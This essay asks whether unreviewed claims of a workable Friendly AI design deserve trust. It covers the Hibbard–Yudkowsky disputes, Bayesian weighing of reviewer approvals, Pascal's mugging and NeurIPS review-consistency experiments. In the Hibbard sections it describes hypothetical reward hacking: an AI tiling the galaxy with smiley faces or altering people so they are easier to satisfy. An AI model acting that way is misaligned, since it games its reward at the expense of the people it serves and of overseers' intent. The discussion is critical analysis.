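# Whether unpublished claims of a workable approach to Friendly AI can be taken seriously before peer review

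## Friendly AI and the people who claimed to know how to build it

Friendly AI is a very powerful artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, brought the term into use around 2001. Most researchers now use the term AI alignment for the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Since 2001, a number of people have claimed to know how to do this. They often set out their ideas in self-published documents, mailing-list messages or forum posts, and some kept the supporting work private. Such claims usually reach readers before any peer review, in which a journal or conference asks experts to assess a manuscript before accepting or rejecting it.

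"Unpublished" can mean that only a small circle can see the work, or that anyone can read it as notes or posts that no journal or conference has reviewed. Outsiders can look for mistakes in public work, but with private work they have only the author's word and whatever people know about the author.

### Where the term came from

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. Its stated mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research appears. The Alignment Forum, a linked site for more technical work, launched in 2018.

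*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the institute's main early document, is nearly book-length. It defines Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour and leaves open what mechanism should produce it. Because it covers every system past that threshold, including ones far beyond human intelligence, a design may not depend on the AI's intelligence staying low or on the AI believing something false. In Yudkowsky's view, such a design might work well for a while but would fail completely later.

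The institute published the document itself in June 2001, after several drafts had circulated, and asked academics and futurists for comments. No journal referees reviewed it, but its opening pages include praise from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and K. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist. Nine years later, Goertzel publicly argued against the institute's central idea.

The name "Friendly AI" lasted until 2014. In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute that year. Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Another commenter later asked Russell about it at an event, and Russell denied coining "alignment". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, also a forum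 post, traces the word from a November 2014 essay by Russell to the naming of the Alignment Forum in July 2018.

The change caused a little confusion, because people now use "alignment" for tasks of very different scope, from getting an AI to try to do what its user wants, to having it work out how to make the whole future go well. Someone who announces a solution to alignment may be claiming much less than Yudkowsky had in mind in 2001, so readers need to find out what the claim covers before they ask whether it is true.

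### Why nobody can simply test it

An approach meant for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, has to work the first time somebody relies on it, and nobody can fully test it before then. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, explain why in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* and describe the alignment of superintelligence as still unsolved. Researchers cannot put a dangerous AI somewhere it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Instead, they test models' honesty, experiment on models that someone has deliberately made misbehave, and probe models' inner workings. Somebody then has to judge how much the results show about what a dangerous AI would do in a real situation, and reasonable experts can disagree.

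In most sciences, later work catches earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted an aether that carried light waves, until experiment and then relativity forced them to drop it. That mistake killed no one, but with an advanced AI, researchers might discover that their theory of safety is wrong only through a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues mainly worry about research done by AI agents, but they expect undetected errors of this kind in human research too.

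So people rely on indirect signs: who made the claim, who has read it, what reviewers or forum commenters thought of it, and whether some part has a proof or a small experiment behind it. Several signs together can seem like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose three checks would each miss a fatal flaw one time in five. If the checks are independent, all three will miss it less than one time in a hundred, but if the checkers all share the same blind spot, they will miss it one time in five, and the second and third checks add nothing. Bowkis and colleagues consider weighing such correlated evidence one of the hardest tasks in the field.

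Some alignment research is easier to judge than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, which he distinguishes from "conceptual alignment research". Nearly all writing about Friendly AI in its first decade was conceptual.

### Rival answers from the start

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an alternative to Yudkowsky's approach in the same year. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted engineers to begin with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more capable machines as basic values, so that human happiness rewards the machine and human unhappiness punishes it. This is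 reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns it reward. Hibbard foresaw some of the dangers, including that a machine maximising average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. Hibbard's model was therefore a mother who values each of her children, and the machine was to have no values in its own interest.

Two years later, Hibbard (2003) criticized the Singularity Institute's plan in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, mainly on political grounds. Hibbard argued that corporations and governments would own the largest AIs and give them values that served profit or power, and that only a public movement and regulation could protect everyone else. Yudkowsky had expected any such regulation to be unworkable. Hibbard also objected that the institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without a rigorous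 standard for any of them. The definition of friendliness required a machine that already understood most human minds, which left the machine's values up to the programmers until it reached that point. Hibbard also thought Bayesian reasoning, the updating of beliefs by the rules of probability, was too thin a model of intelligence. Some of these objections are opinions about politics or minds, but anyone could quickly check the complaint about undefined words against the guidelines.

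By then Yudkowsky was moving on to a new proposal, collective volition. A powerful but non-sentient process would work out what humanity as a whole would want, and a superintelligence would take the answer as its goal. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, granted that the undefined words were gone, but doubted that predictions of everyone's wishes would converge on one answer. The institute was also inconsistent in deriding plans like Hibbard's because a machine might fill the universe with little smiley faces, while assuming that its own system would recognise a human scream.

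The 2005 critique also addressed unpublished work. The institute had described a plan to build an AI together with a mathematical proof that the AI's main goal would never change, however the system evolved. Hibbard called the idea interesting and noted that the institute had published no details, but still objected to it using Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. This objection is weak because it leaves open whether the statement the institute wanted to prove is one of them. But without published details, no outsider could say what that statement was.

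Hibbard's own plan had a worse problem. On a mailing list in May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that either "euphoride", presumably a bliss drug, or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy a machine with such goals. The machine would appear to work until it could replace humans with the mannequins. In a later version of the objection, the machine tiles the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular algorithm. He also protested that any superintelligence would tell a real smile from a picture of one at least as well as people do.

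Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) addressed that protest with a story, which Yudkowsky admitted might not be true, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network sorted new photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others in sunshine, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images, and 2 to the power of *that* number of ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of examples fits a vast number of those divisions, including some that count a molecular smiley face as a smile. Greater intelligence alone does not lead an AI to the division its programmers wanted.

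Hibbard eventually gave up the plan. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) identified a different fault from the smiley faces: the AI would increase its own reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. This is rather close to the bliss drug described on a mailing list in 2003. The plan had meanwhile appeared in a 2004 symposium paper and a 2008 article in a peer-reviewed journal, although the AI theorist Marcus Hutter had described the general problem in a 2005 book. The mailing-list remark therefore came closer to the flaw than the reviewed article did five years later, but this is one case, and nobody has counted the mailing-list remarks that were wrong. *Magical Categories* presents the 2001 piece as the product of a peer-reviewed journal, but Hibbard calls it a column, and it ran in the newsletter of a computer graphics society.

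Other people's answers differed from both men's. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the AI writer J. Storrs Hall proposed giving AIs a conscience and expected them to become more moral as they became smarter. He argued that lying, cheating and stealing bring benefits only in the short run, and that a clever machine would see this. Hall also thought it would probably take a full decade to get from the first general, self-improving AIs to ones significantly more capable than people.

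Goertzel put more faith in experiment. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying them to develop a theory of machine ethics. He thought a proof of safety was probably out of reach, partly because nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. Yet he said that his own GOLEM design, which needs far too much computing power to be practical, was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had made public, though he could hardly compare it with unpublished work.

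In a reply to the charity evaluator GiveWell's critical assessment of the institute, Yudkowsky remarked that Goertzel, Hall and Hibbard had all called the institute's pursuit of Friendly AI silly because the solution was obvious, but that each had a different solution in mind. He added that for the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the obvious solution was to merge humans with AIs.

Some of these answers overlap. Hibbard thought that collective volition, once cleared of confusion, came close to his own scheme. Other answers conflict. If intelligence brings morality with it, as Hall expected, there is little need to hard-wire love or to compute humanity's wishes. If a weak AI's good behaviour is no guide to a strong one's, as Yudkowsky held, Goertzel's toddlers cannot settle much. When four people each insist that only their own approach will work, at most one of them is correct, and a reader who believes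 one of the four at random will be wrong at least three times in four. An author's certainty is therefore poor evidence, and this includes Yudkowsky's. He complained in *Magical Categories* that there was "no professional certification test" for people who talk about AI morality, which meant that he had not passed one either.

### From private notes to a confirmed result

A hunch differs from a result mostly in how many other people have had a chance to find flaws in it. Only the author and perhaps a few confidants can check private notes for mistakes. Writing an idea down still helps the author, because gaps that are easy to overlook in one's head tend to show on paper, but it doesn't help outsiders. As far as outsiders could tell, the institute's proof plan was at the private-notes stage in 2005.

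Posting a claim to a forum or mailing list lets strangers criticize it. Hibbard's 2003 critique drew a response from the institute and then a long argument on the list. But whether the right people read a post is partly luck, and silence may mean either that readers found no error or that nobody read it.

A preprint is a paper that its author posts publicly before, or without, peer review, so nobody independent has vouched for it, however polished it looks. It does give readers a complete and stable text. *Creating Friendly AI* qualifies, as it has a version number, a glossary and about 280 pages, and Hibbard could cite it by section and quote the sentences he disagreed with.

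Peer review adds the judgement of experts whom the author did not choose. They read the argument and can demand changes, but they seldom redo the work. Hibbard's 2008 article passed review with its central mistake uncorrected.

Citations after publication show little more than that other people noticed the work. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk, for instance, cites Hibbard's 2001 column as a technical failure. Independent confirmation is much stronger evidence, because someone else has reached the same result by their own route. In the disputes of those years, an objection came closer to that standard than any design did. Hutter's book and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey both described a general problem with reward-driven AI, of which Hibbard's error was an instance. Hibbard agreed with this objection, which ruled out his own proposal.

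## What it means to take a claim seriously

Taking a claim about Friendly AI seriously can mean reading it, believing it, funding its author, or relying on it when building an AI. These responses need different amounts of evidence, mainly because a mistake does much more harm in some cases than in others. Two people who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about whether to take a claim seriously, because one means reading it and the other means relying on it.

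It can make sense to read a claim that is probably false, because reading it takes only an hour or a day, and the reader may learn something from the mistake if the claim turns out to be wrong.

A reader who sees one chance in fifty that a claim is sound should believe it only to that degree, whatever they might gain or lose by acting on it. A reader can also accept part of a case and doubt the rest. In a 2011 interview with representatives of the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell accepted that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence and that a Friendly one would do enormous good, but he was still "a pretty long way from sold" on the institute's team and approach.

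A funder risks money that could have been spent on something else, but can pay in stages and stop, and the money pays for future work. So it can be reasonable to back an author whose present claim is probably wrong, if the question is good and the author seems able to make progress on it. The institute's representatives did not tell Karnofsky that they had a finished design. They were spending about $500,000 a year, partly on theoretical groundwork, and one of their main open questions was how a system could keep rewriting its own code while keeping the same goal. Building a Friendly AI might later cost several million dollars a year.

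Relying on a claim means building a powerful AI that will be safe only if the claim is true. It may be impossible to correct a mistake after that, so relying on a claim requires far more evidence than any other response to it.

### A direction, a design or a guarantee

The evidence a claim needs also depends on how much its author is claiming. "An AI should learn what people value by observing them" is a promising direction, but it is so vague that it is hard to refute and nobody could build anything from it. A worked-out design describes a mechanism in enough detail for a stranger to look for the step that fails. Hibbard's 2001 plan was detailed enough for Yudkowsky to describe how it would go wrong. A guarantee is a claim that no step fails under the conditions its author states, so a single counterexample within those conditions refutes it.

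People can easily slide from one of these to another, as they did in a LessWrong discussion in about January 2014, under a post on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). One commenter wanted to work out people's values by running a formally specified procedure on information about their brains. Another worried that the results might have unfortunate implications, and the proposer replied that the procedure was "right by definition" for the people sampled. Someone else pointed out that a formal specification can be exact and still be the wrong one.

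A sceptic then pressed for details, and the proposer described a test. Researchers would extract some volunteers' values, predict from them what an AI should do in serious moral decisions, and keep the predictions hidden. They would then check whether the volunteers made the same decisions or at least endorsed the predicted ones. The sceptic doubted that this was enough, because people might approve of everything the AI proposed and it could still do terrible damage once it began to change the real world. The sceptic added that the proposer had at first seemed to have a process that was guaranteed not to go wrong. The proposer denied having solved Friendliness, said that claiming to have done so would be "a crackpot sort of claim", and spoke only of "a bunch of research notes" that would leave many questions open even if they all worked out.

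The word "guaranteed" came from the sceptic. The proposer may have meant only that the procedure would define the right answer, not that a machine built around it would be safe. Still, "right by definition" sounds like a guarantee, so the sceptic's reading was fair. Someone who read only the first few messages would have thought the proposer was making a much bolder claim than the proposer was willing to defend. Asking an author directly which of the three they are offering takes a minute and can prevent a long argument. The proposer's candour reflects well on the proposer, but it isn't evidence for the notes, which the sceptic knew only from summaries in the thread.

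Even a guarantee that many people have checked may not be safe to rely on. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that it was friendly. The institute believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome at more than 90% if the institute then switched the machine on.

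Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for that figure, so it is best read as a strong hunch. His reasons are more useful. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who feared that a safety proof might contain an error or rest on a faulty definition of safety, as often happens with security proofs in cryptography. Karnofsky added that the programmers could express their values perfectly and those values could still lead to catastrophe. The AI could also have a flawed picture of the world, and the flaw might show only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. The 100 checkers might have examined every line of the argument without addressing any of these problems. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them, as would be the case here.

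### How far a favourable verdict should move a reader

Suppose 1,000 people each claim to have a workable design, and one of them is right. A reviewer approves 80% of workable designs and 5% of unworkable ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of claims that are right. On average, the reviewer would approve 0.8 workable designs and about 50 unworkable ones, so an approved design would have about a 1.6% chance of being workable.

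The probability is this low, even though the reviewer catches 95% of the bad designs, because there are so many bad designs that the few that slip through still far outnumber the good one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer and is easier to extend. The odds that a design is sound start at 1 to 999, and each approval multiplies them by 16, because a sound design is 16 times as likely as an unsound one to win approval (80% divided by 5%).

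If further reviewers are just as good and make their mistakes independently, the odds climb quickly:

| Reviewers who all approve | Sound designs left, on average | Unsound designs left, on average | Chance that an approved design is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 0.80 | 50 | 1.6% |
| Two | 0.64 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Three | 0.51 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Four | 0.41 | 0.006 | 98.5% |

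If the second reviewer shares all of the first one's blind spots, the chance stays at 1.6%. Partial overlap is probably more realistic. Suppose the second reviewer still approves 80% of sound designs and half of the unsound ones that the first approved. The chance then rises to only about 2.5%, compared with 20% if the second reviewer were independent. If the reviewers trained together or learned the subject from the same few essays, the chance may well be closer to 2.5%.

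The result also depends on what share of such claims are sound to begin with. If one in 100 were sound, a single approval would raise the chance that a given claim is sound to about 14%. If only one in 10,000 were, the chance after approval would still be less than 0.2%. Two readers can therefore agree that a review was competent and honest and still disagree about the claim, because they started from different estimates of how often such claims are right.

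Strict screening also rejects sound designs. A single reviewer rejects the one sound design one time in five. If a design needs four approvals, the sound one fails to get them 59% of the time. That failure rate may be acceptable when deciding whether to build an AI, but it is far too high for deciding what to read.

### A design worth an hour and no more

Suppose a stranger sends a safety researcher a thirty-page design, and a competent colleague has already read it and found no mistake. Using the invented figures, the design has a 1.6% chance of being sound. If a sound design would save other researchers only 1,000 hours of work, an hour spent reading this one would save them 16 hours on average, so the researcher should read it.

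The researcher should also think the claim is almost certainly wrong, which is consistent with taking it seriously. Whether to fund the stranger is less clear. A small grant for a public write-up complete enough for others to check might be worthwhile because it would produce more evidence. A five-year salary would be hard to defend at these odds unless the funder had other reasons to think well of the author.

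The claim is far too uncertain to rely on. Suppose a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, and the builders could wait instead. Going ahead would then make sense only if the chance of success were above 99%. That chance is 1.6% after one approval, and would still be only 98.5% after four independent approvals.

Waiting may not be safe. The sceptic in the LessWrong thread thought that people would eventually have to risk getting Friendly AI wrong, because disaster was more likely if they did nothing. This is a serious reason to accept a less reliable design. Builders who faced a 60% chance of catastrophe without a design would do better with one that fails 40% of the time. But the stranger's design fails more than 98% of the time, so it would be an improvement only if disaster were otherwise almost certain.

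### The argument from a tiny chance

Some people have argued that with stakes this high, hardly any evidence is necessary. GiveWell often heard that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. Supporters of the Singularity Institute told Karnofsky that it was a good investment even if its arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one might like. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

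1. An unsafe superintelligence could wipe out humanity, so preventing one is worth an enormous amount.
2. The claim has some chance, however small, of being right and making the difference.
3. The value of supporting the claim is that chance multiplied by what is at stake.
4. The stakes are so high that this product is larger than for anything else a donor could do with the money.
5. Donors should choose whatever has the largest product.

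It follows that donors should support the claim.

Karnofsky accepted that the stakes were enormous. But he thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect it did have would be to increase it. It is hard to deny that a claim has some chance of success, but a tiny chance of saving everyone is a poor reason to support a project that has a larger chance of doing the opposite.

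High stakes also don't favour one project over others that might prevent the same catastrophe, because the stakes are the same for all of them. The donor should therefore pick the project with the best chance of preventing it. Even if only one group is working on the problem now, donors don't have to fund it. Karnofsky suggested that those who cared about extinction could put their money into a fund and wait for a better organisation.

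The best-known difficulty with the remaining rule, always choosing the largest product, is Pascal's mugging. The name plays on Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless given five dollars. The carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is unimaginably larger.

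The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a tiny probability multiplied by 3^^^^3 is still gigantic, so under the rule the victim should pay. Giving complicated stories a lower probability doesn't help much, because such a number takes only a few symbols to write down, and a threat can therefore grow far faster than its description. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that reasoned this way. He would not have paid the five dollars himself, but he admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why not.

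The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) made the arithmetic easier to follow in a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal many times over if he hands over his wallet. Pascal reasonably replies that the bigger the promised repayment, the less likely he is to receive it. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he would keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can then expect to gain 100 happy days on average by giving up one, and he hands over the wallet. Arguably, his mistake was to name a single probability before he knew the size of the promise.

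GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) turned Pascal's first answer into a formula. It gives the example of choosing between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people sensibly prefer the second, because three reviews are too few to outweigh the expectation that a restaurant will be about average.

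GiveWell started from the assumption that the good done by charitable projects follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If someone estimates that a project will do an amount of good X, the estimate may be so rough that its standard deviation is also X. Bayes' theorem combines the starting average with the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain, and the result is X/(X² + 1). That is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.01 when X is 100. So when the error is as large as the estimate, raising the estimate above 1 lowers the adjusted figure. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the underlying mathematics at GiveWell's request.

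The formula doesn't rule out every large claim, because it assumes bell curves and uncertainty that grows in proportion to the promise. If good evidence held the error down to 1, the adjusted estimate would be X/2, and a bigger promise would again be worth more. The calculation therefore gives an author a reason to supply evidence, which the tiny-chance argument does not. GiveWell pointed out that if donors ranked charities by claimed expected value alone, charities could announce world-changing programmes and disclose nothing that might lower the estimate. Authors who keep their designs private would have the same incentive to promise a lot and disclose little.

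The institute did not defend the tiny-chance argument either. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky called it a Pascal's mugging and said he would endorse the project only if it passed basic hurdles of credibility and had a workable approach. The institute's side replied, "We agree with you on that", and added that others might make the argument on the institute's behalf, but the institute did not. A year later, Karnofsky said the most prominent people associated with the institute, including Yudkowsky, still tended to reject the argument.

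Critics can also misuse the idea of Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, warns that the term requires very small probabilities as well as very high stakes. People sometimes apply it to anything with high stakes. A claim with a 20% chance of being sound isn't a Pascal's mugging, even if a great deal depends on it.

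Readers also should not protect themselves by setting the probability of every grand claim at practically zero. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) describes someone who does this and must therefore keep disbelieving the stranger even after he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. Less spectacular evidence can fail to persuade for the same reason. A reader who starts at one chance in a thousand needs three independent approvals, like the invented ones above, to think a design more likely sound than not, while a reader who starts at one in 10^100 needs more than eighty.

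## What peer review checks and how reliable it is

The calculations above used imaginary reviewers. In practice, approval of a research claim usually comes from peer review, and how much that approval should change a reader's confidence in the claim depends on what referees check and how often they miss something.

### From submission to verdict

At a journal, an editor first decides whether a manuscript is worth sending out for review. If it is, the editor invites referees, usually at least two specialists, to write reports on it. The author does not learn who they are, and many journals also hide the author's name from them. The referees recommend acceptance, rejection or revision. Authors whose manuscripts are not rejected at this stage usually have to revise them, sometimes through several rounds, before the editor makes a final decision.

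In machine learning, the field closest to most alignment research, conferences do most of the peer review, on a fixed timetable. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 round at NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences. Authors submitted 9,122 papers by 28 May. Nearly every paper had at least three unpaid reviewers, who wrote reports and scored it from 1 to 10. Authors had a week to respond, and then the reviewers discussed the paper. An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, recommended a decision. Still more senior people settled the borderline cases, and authors heard the result on 28 September.

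Referees look for errors, but they rarely go through every step. The NeurIPS form asked reviewers to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, and only a 5 meant that they had checked the mathematics and other details carefully. A reviewer could be "fairly confident", a 3, without having done so. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices, where authors often put their full proofs.

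Referees also check whether the idea is new and whether the paper describes other people's positions fairly. These checks can matter a lot for a claim about Friendly AI. For instance, a referee who knew Marcus Hutter's 2005 book could have caught the mistake in Hibbard's 2008 article.

Referees also judge whether the work is significant, and they can reject a sound paper because they find it dull. The chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) call correctness mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify. They call significance entirely subjective, because it depends on a research community's taste in problems.

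Acceptance also confers status, which ICLR's chairs include among the purposes of review. Policymakers and businesses who can't assess a paper themselves rely on the conference's approval, and institutions use it when awarding jobs and grants. But outsiders usually learn only that a paper was accepted, not how much of the decision rested on correctness and how much on taste.

### The strict rule and Perelman's proof

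In 2011, the LessWrong post *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* started an argument about how much weight readers should give to peer review. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute.) One comment paraphrased a speaker at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism, a meeting for people who campaign against pseudoscience. The speaker said that authors who haven't passed peer review almost certainly couldn't pass it, and that readers have no reason to treat their work differently from "the ramblings of the Time Cube guy". Time Cube was a website whose author insisted that every day is really four days at once. A milder view in the same thread was that unpublished work "might be correct, but it's not science".

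The speaker's rule of ignoring unreviewed work depends on a guess about why that work is unreviewed. If nearly everyone who could pass review had already done so, the unreviewed work would mostly be work that couldn't pass, and readers would miss little by ignoring it.

One counterexample is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem dating from 1904. Perelman, a Russian mathematician, posted the proof in preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never published them in a journal. A commenter wrote that if his work isn't science, then being correct is more important than being scientific.

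Other commenters replied that experts had checked the proof. The American Mathematical Society had published a refereed book on it, and the *Asian Journal of Mathematics* had published an article, though the journal's refereeing was controversial. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered Perelman its prize for the problem only in 2010, because its rules required a solution to stand unchallenged for some years after refereed publication. So the proof passed a harder test than most journal articles do, although Perelman hadn't submitted it to a journal.

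Someone else wondered whether anyone would have noticed the preprints if Perelman had been "some guy". Perelman was already well known among geometers, having proved another long-standing conjecture in 1994. One commenter replied that an unknown author might have had to write to a few mathematicians, as Srinivasa Ramanujan did. Ramanujan, a largely self-taught clerk in Madras, wrote to three mathematicians in England before one of them, G. H. Hardy, took up his work in 1913. The commenter thought the barrier was fairly low, since Ramanujan had needed three letters rather than twenty.

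Another commenter asked how many Ramanujans gave up before anyone wrote back, and nobody in the thread knew. We know about Ramanujan's three letters because the third one worked, so they are a poor guide to the average unknown genius's chances. The commenter suggested looking for gifted people who had given up and were later discovered by accident, which would be a better sample if anyone could collect it. Ramanujan also had an advantage that most people with a theory of Friendly AI lack, because his letters were full of formulas and Hardy could prove some of them himself.

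A defender of the rule complained that one remarkable exception cannot refute a rule of thumb, and asked in a mock questionnaire whether the overwhelming majority of papers that appear only as preprints are comparable to Perelman's proof. Someone replied that most journal papers aren't comparable to it either, and that many are wrong. A mathematician in the thread thought that most published mathematics was correct but less important, and added that mathematicians are somewhat more likely to look at a preprint once a good journal has accepted it.

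I think the defender is right about a rule of thumb, but the speaker had proposed something much stronger.

Review status is a sensible guide to what to read first when a reader knows nothing else about a paper. The speaker's version ranks a careful preprint by a respected expert no higher than Time Cube, which ignores everything else the reader knows. A lack of review should lower a reader's confidence that a claim is sound, but other evidence can raise it again.

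Following the rule strictly also exposes a reader to publication bias, as one commenter pointed out. Journals prefer positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that these make up more than 85% of the literature. Suppose twenty teams test a safety method that doesn't work, and one gets a good result by luck. If only that team publishes, people who read nothing but journals will think the method works. They would also have missed Yudkowsky's 2003 objection to Hibbard's plan, which he made on a mailing list.

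### The same papers before two committees

Two competent groups of referees would nearly always agree if their verdicts depended mainly on the papers. NeurIPS has twice tested whether they do. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. In 2021, Beygelzimer and three colleagues did the same with more than five times as many papers, without telling the committees that any paper had a duplicate.

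| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Chance that the other committee rejected an accepted paper | 49% | 51% |
| Chance that the other committee accepted a rejected paper | 18% | 15% |

The 580 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.

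In 2021 the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, which is better than the 35% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Even so, an accepted paper had only about an even chance of being accepted if it were reviewed again. The committees agreed even less about which papers deserved special prominence. One picked 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

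Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to opinion. They treated each score as the sum of the quality that all of a paper's reviewers see in it, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal view of that paper. After they removed differences in generosity, the variance was 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for personal views. About half of the remaining variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

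That estimate may overstate how much reviewers agree. Averaging three scores cancels out much of the personal opinion, so with an even split the two committees' average scores should have had a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, fitted a model to the 0.55 and found that personal noise had about 2.45 times the variance of shared quality, which would mean that reviewers share only 29% of the variation in a single score. Their model also predicts that a second committee would accept about half of the first one's papers, as happened both times. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation had predicted about 63%, though so few papers were accepted in 2014 that the difference between this prediction and the result could be chance.

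After the 2021 experiment, the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had split. In 48% of replies, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted because each had a flaw it considered fatal. Other papers may have had fatal flaws that both committees missed.

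Perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting their references. The committees would always agree, but their choices would be worthless.

A more direct way to test referees is to plant an error and see who finds it. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw. This is only one experiment, and other flaws may be much easier to spot, but it is a strong reason not to assume that referees have checked the details.

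### Referee scores and later citations

Other studies compare what referees thought of a piece of work with how often people later cited it. Li and Agha (2015) examined projects that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that proposals with better review scores led to more publications and citations. Card and DellaVigna (2020) followed papers submitted to four leading economics journals, and found that papers the referees recommended more strongly tended to receive more citations.

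The results from machine learning are less encouraging. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores of all 414 accepted papers with their citations and found a correlation of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The reviewers' ratings of their own confidence correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25, perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts readers. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, scores correlated weakly with citations, at 0.22, although one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at recognizing strong ones.

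This is partly a statistical effect, because accepted papers mostly have high scores and a correlation is harder to find within a narrow range. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a paper with an interesting mistake can collect many. All of these studies tested whether referees could predict attention, and a referee might do that well but miss errors, or catch errors but predict attention badly.

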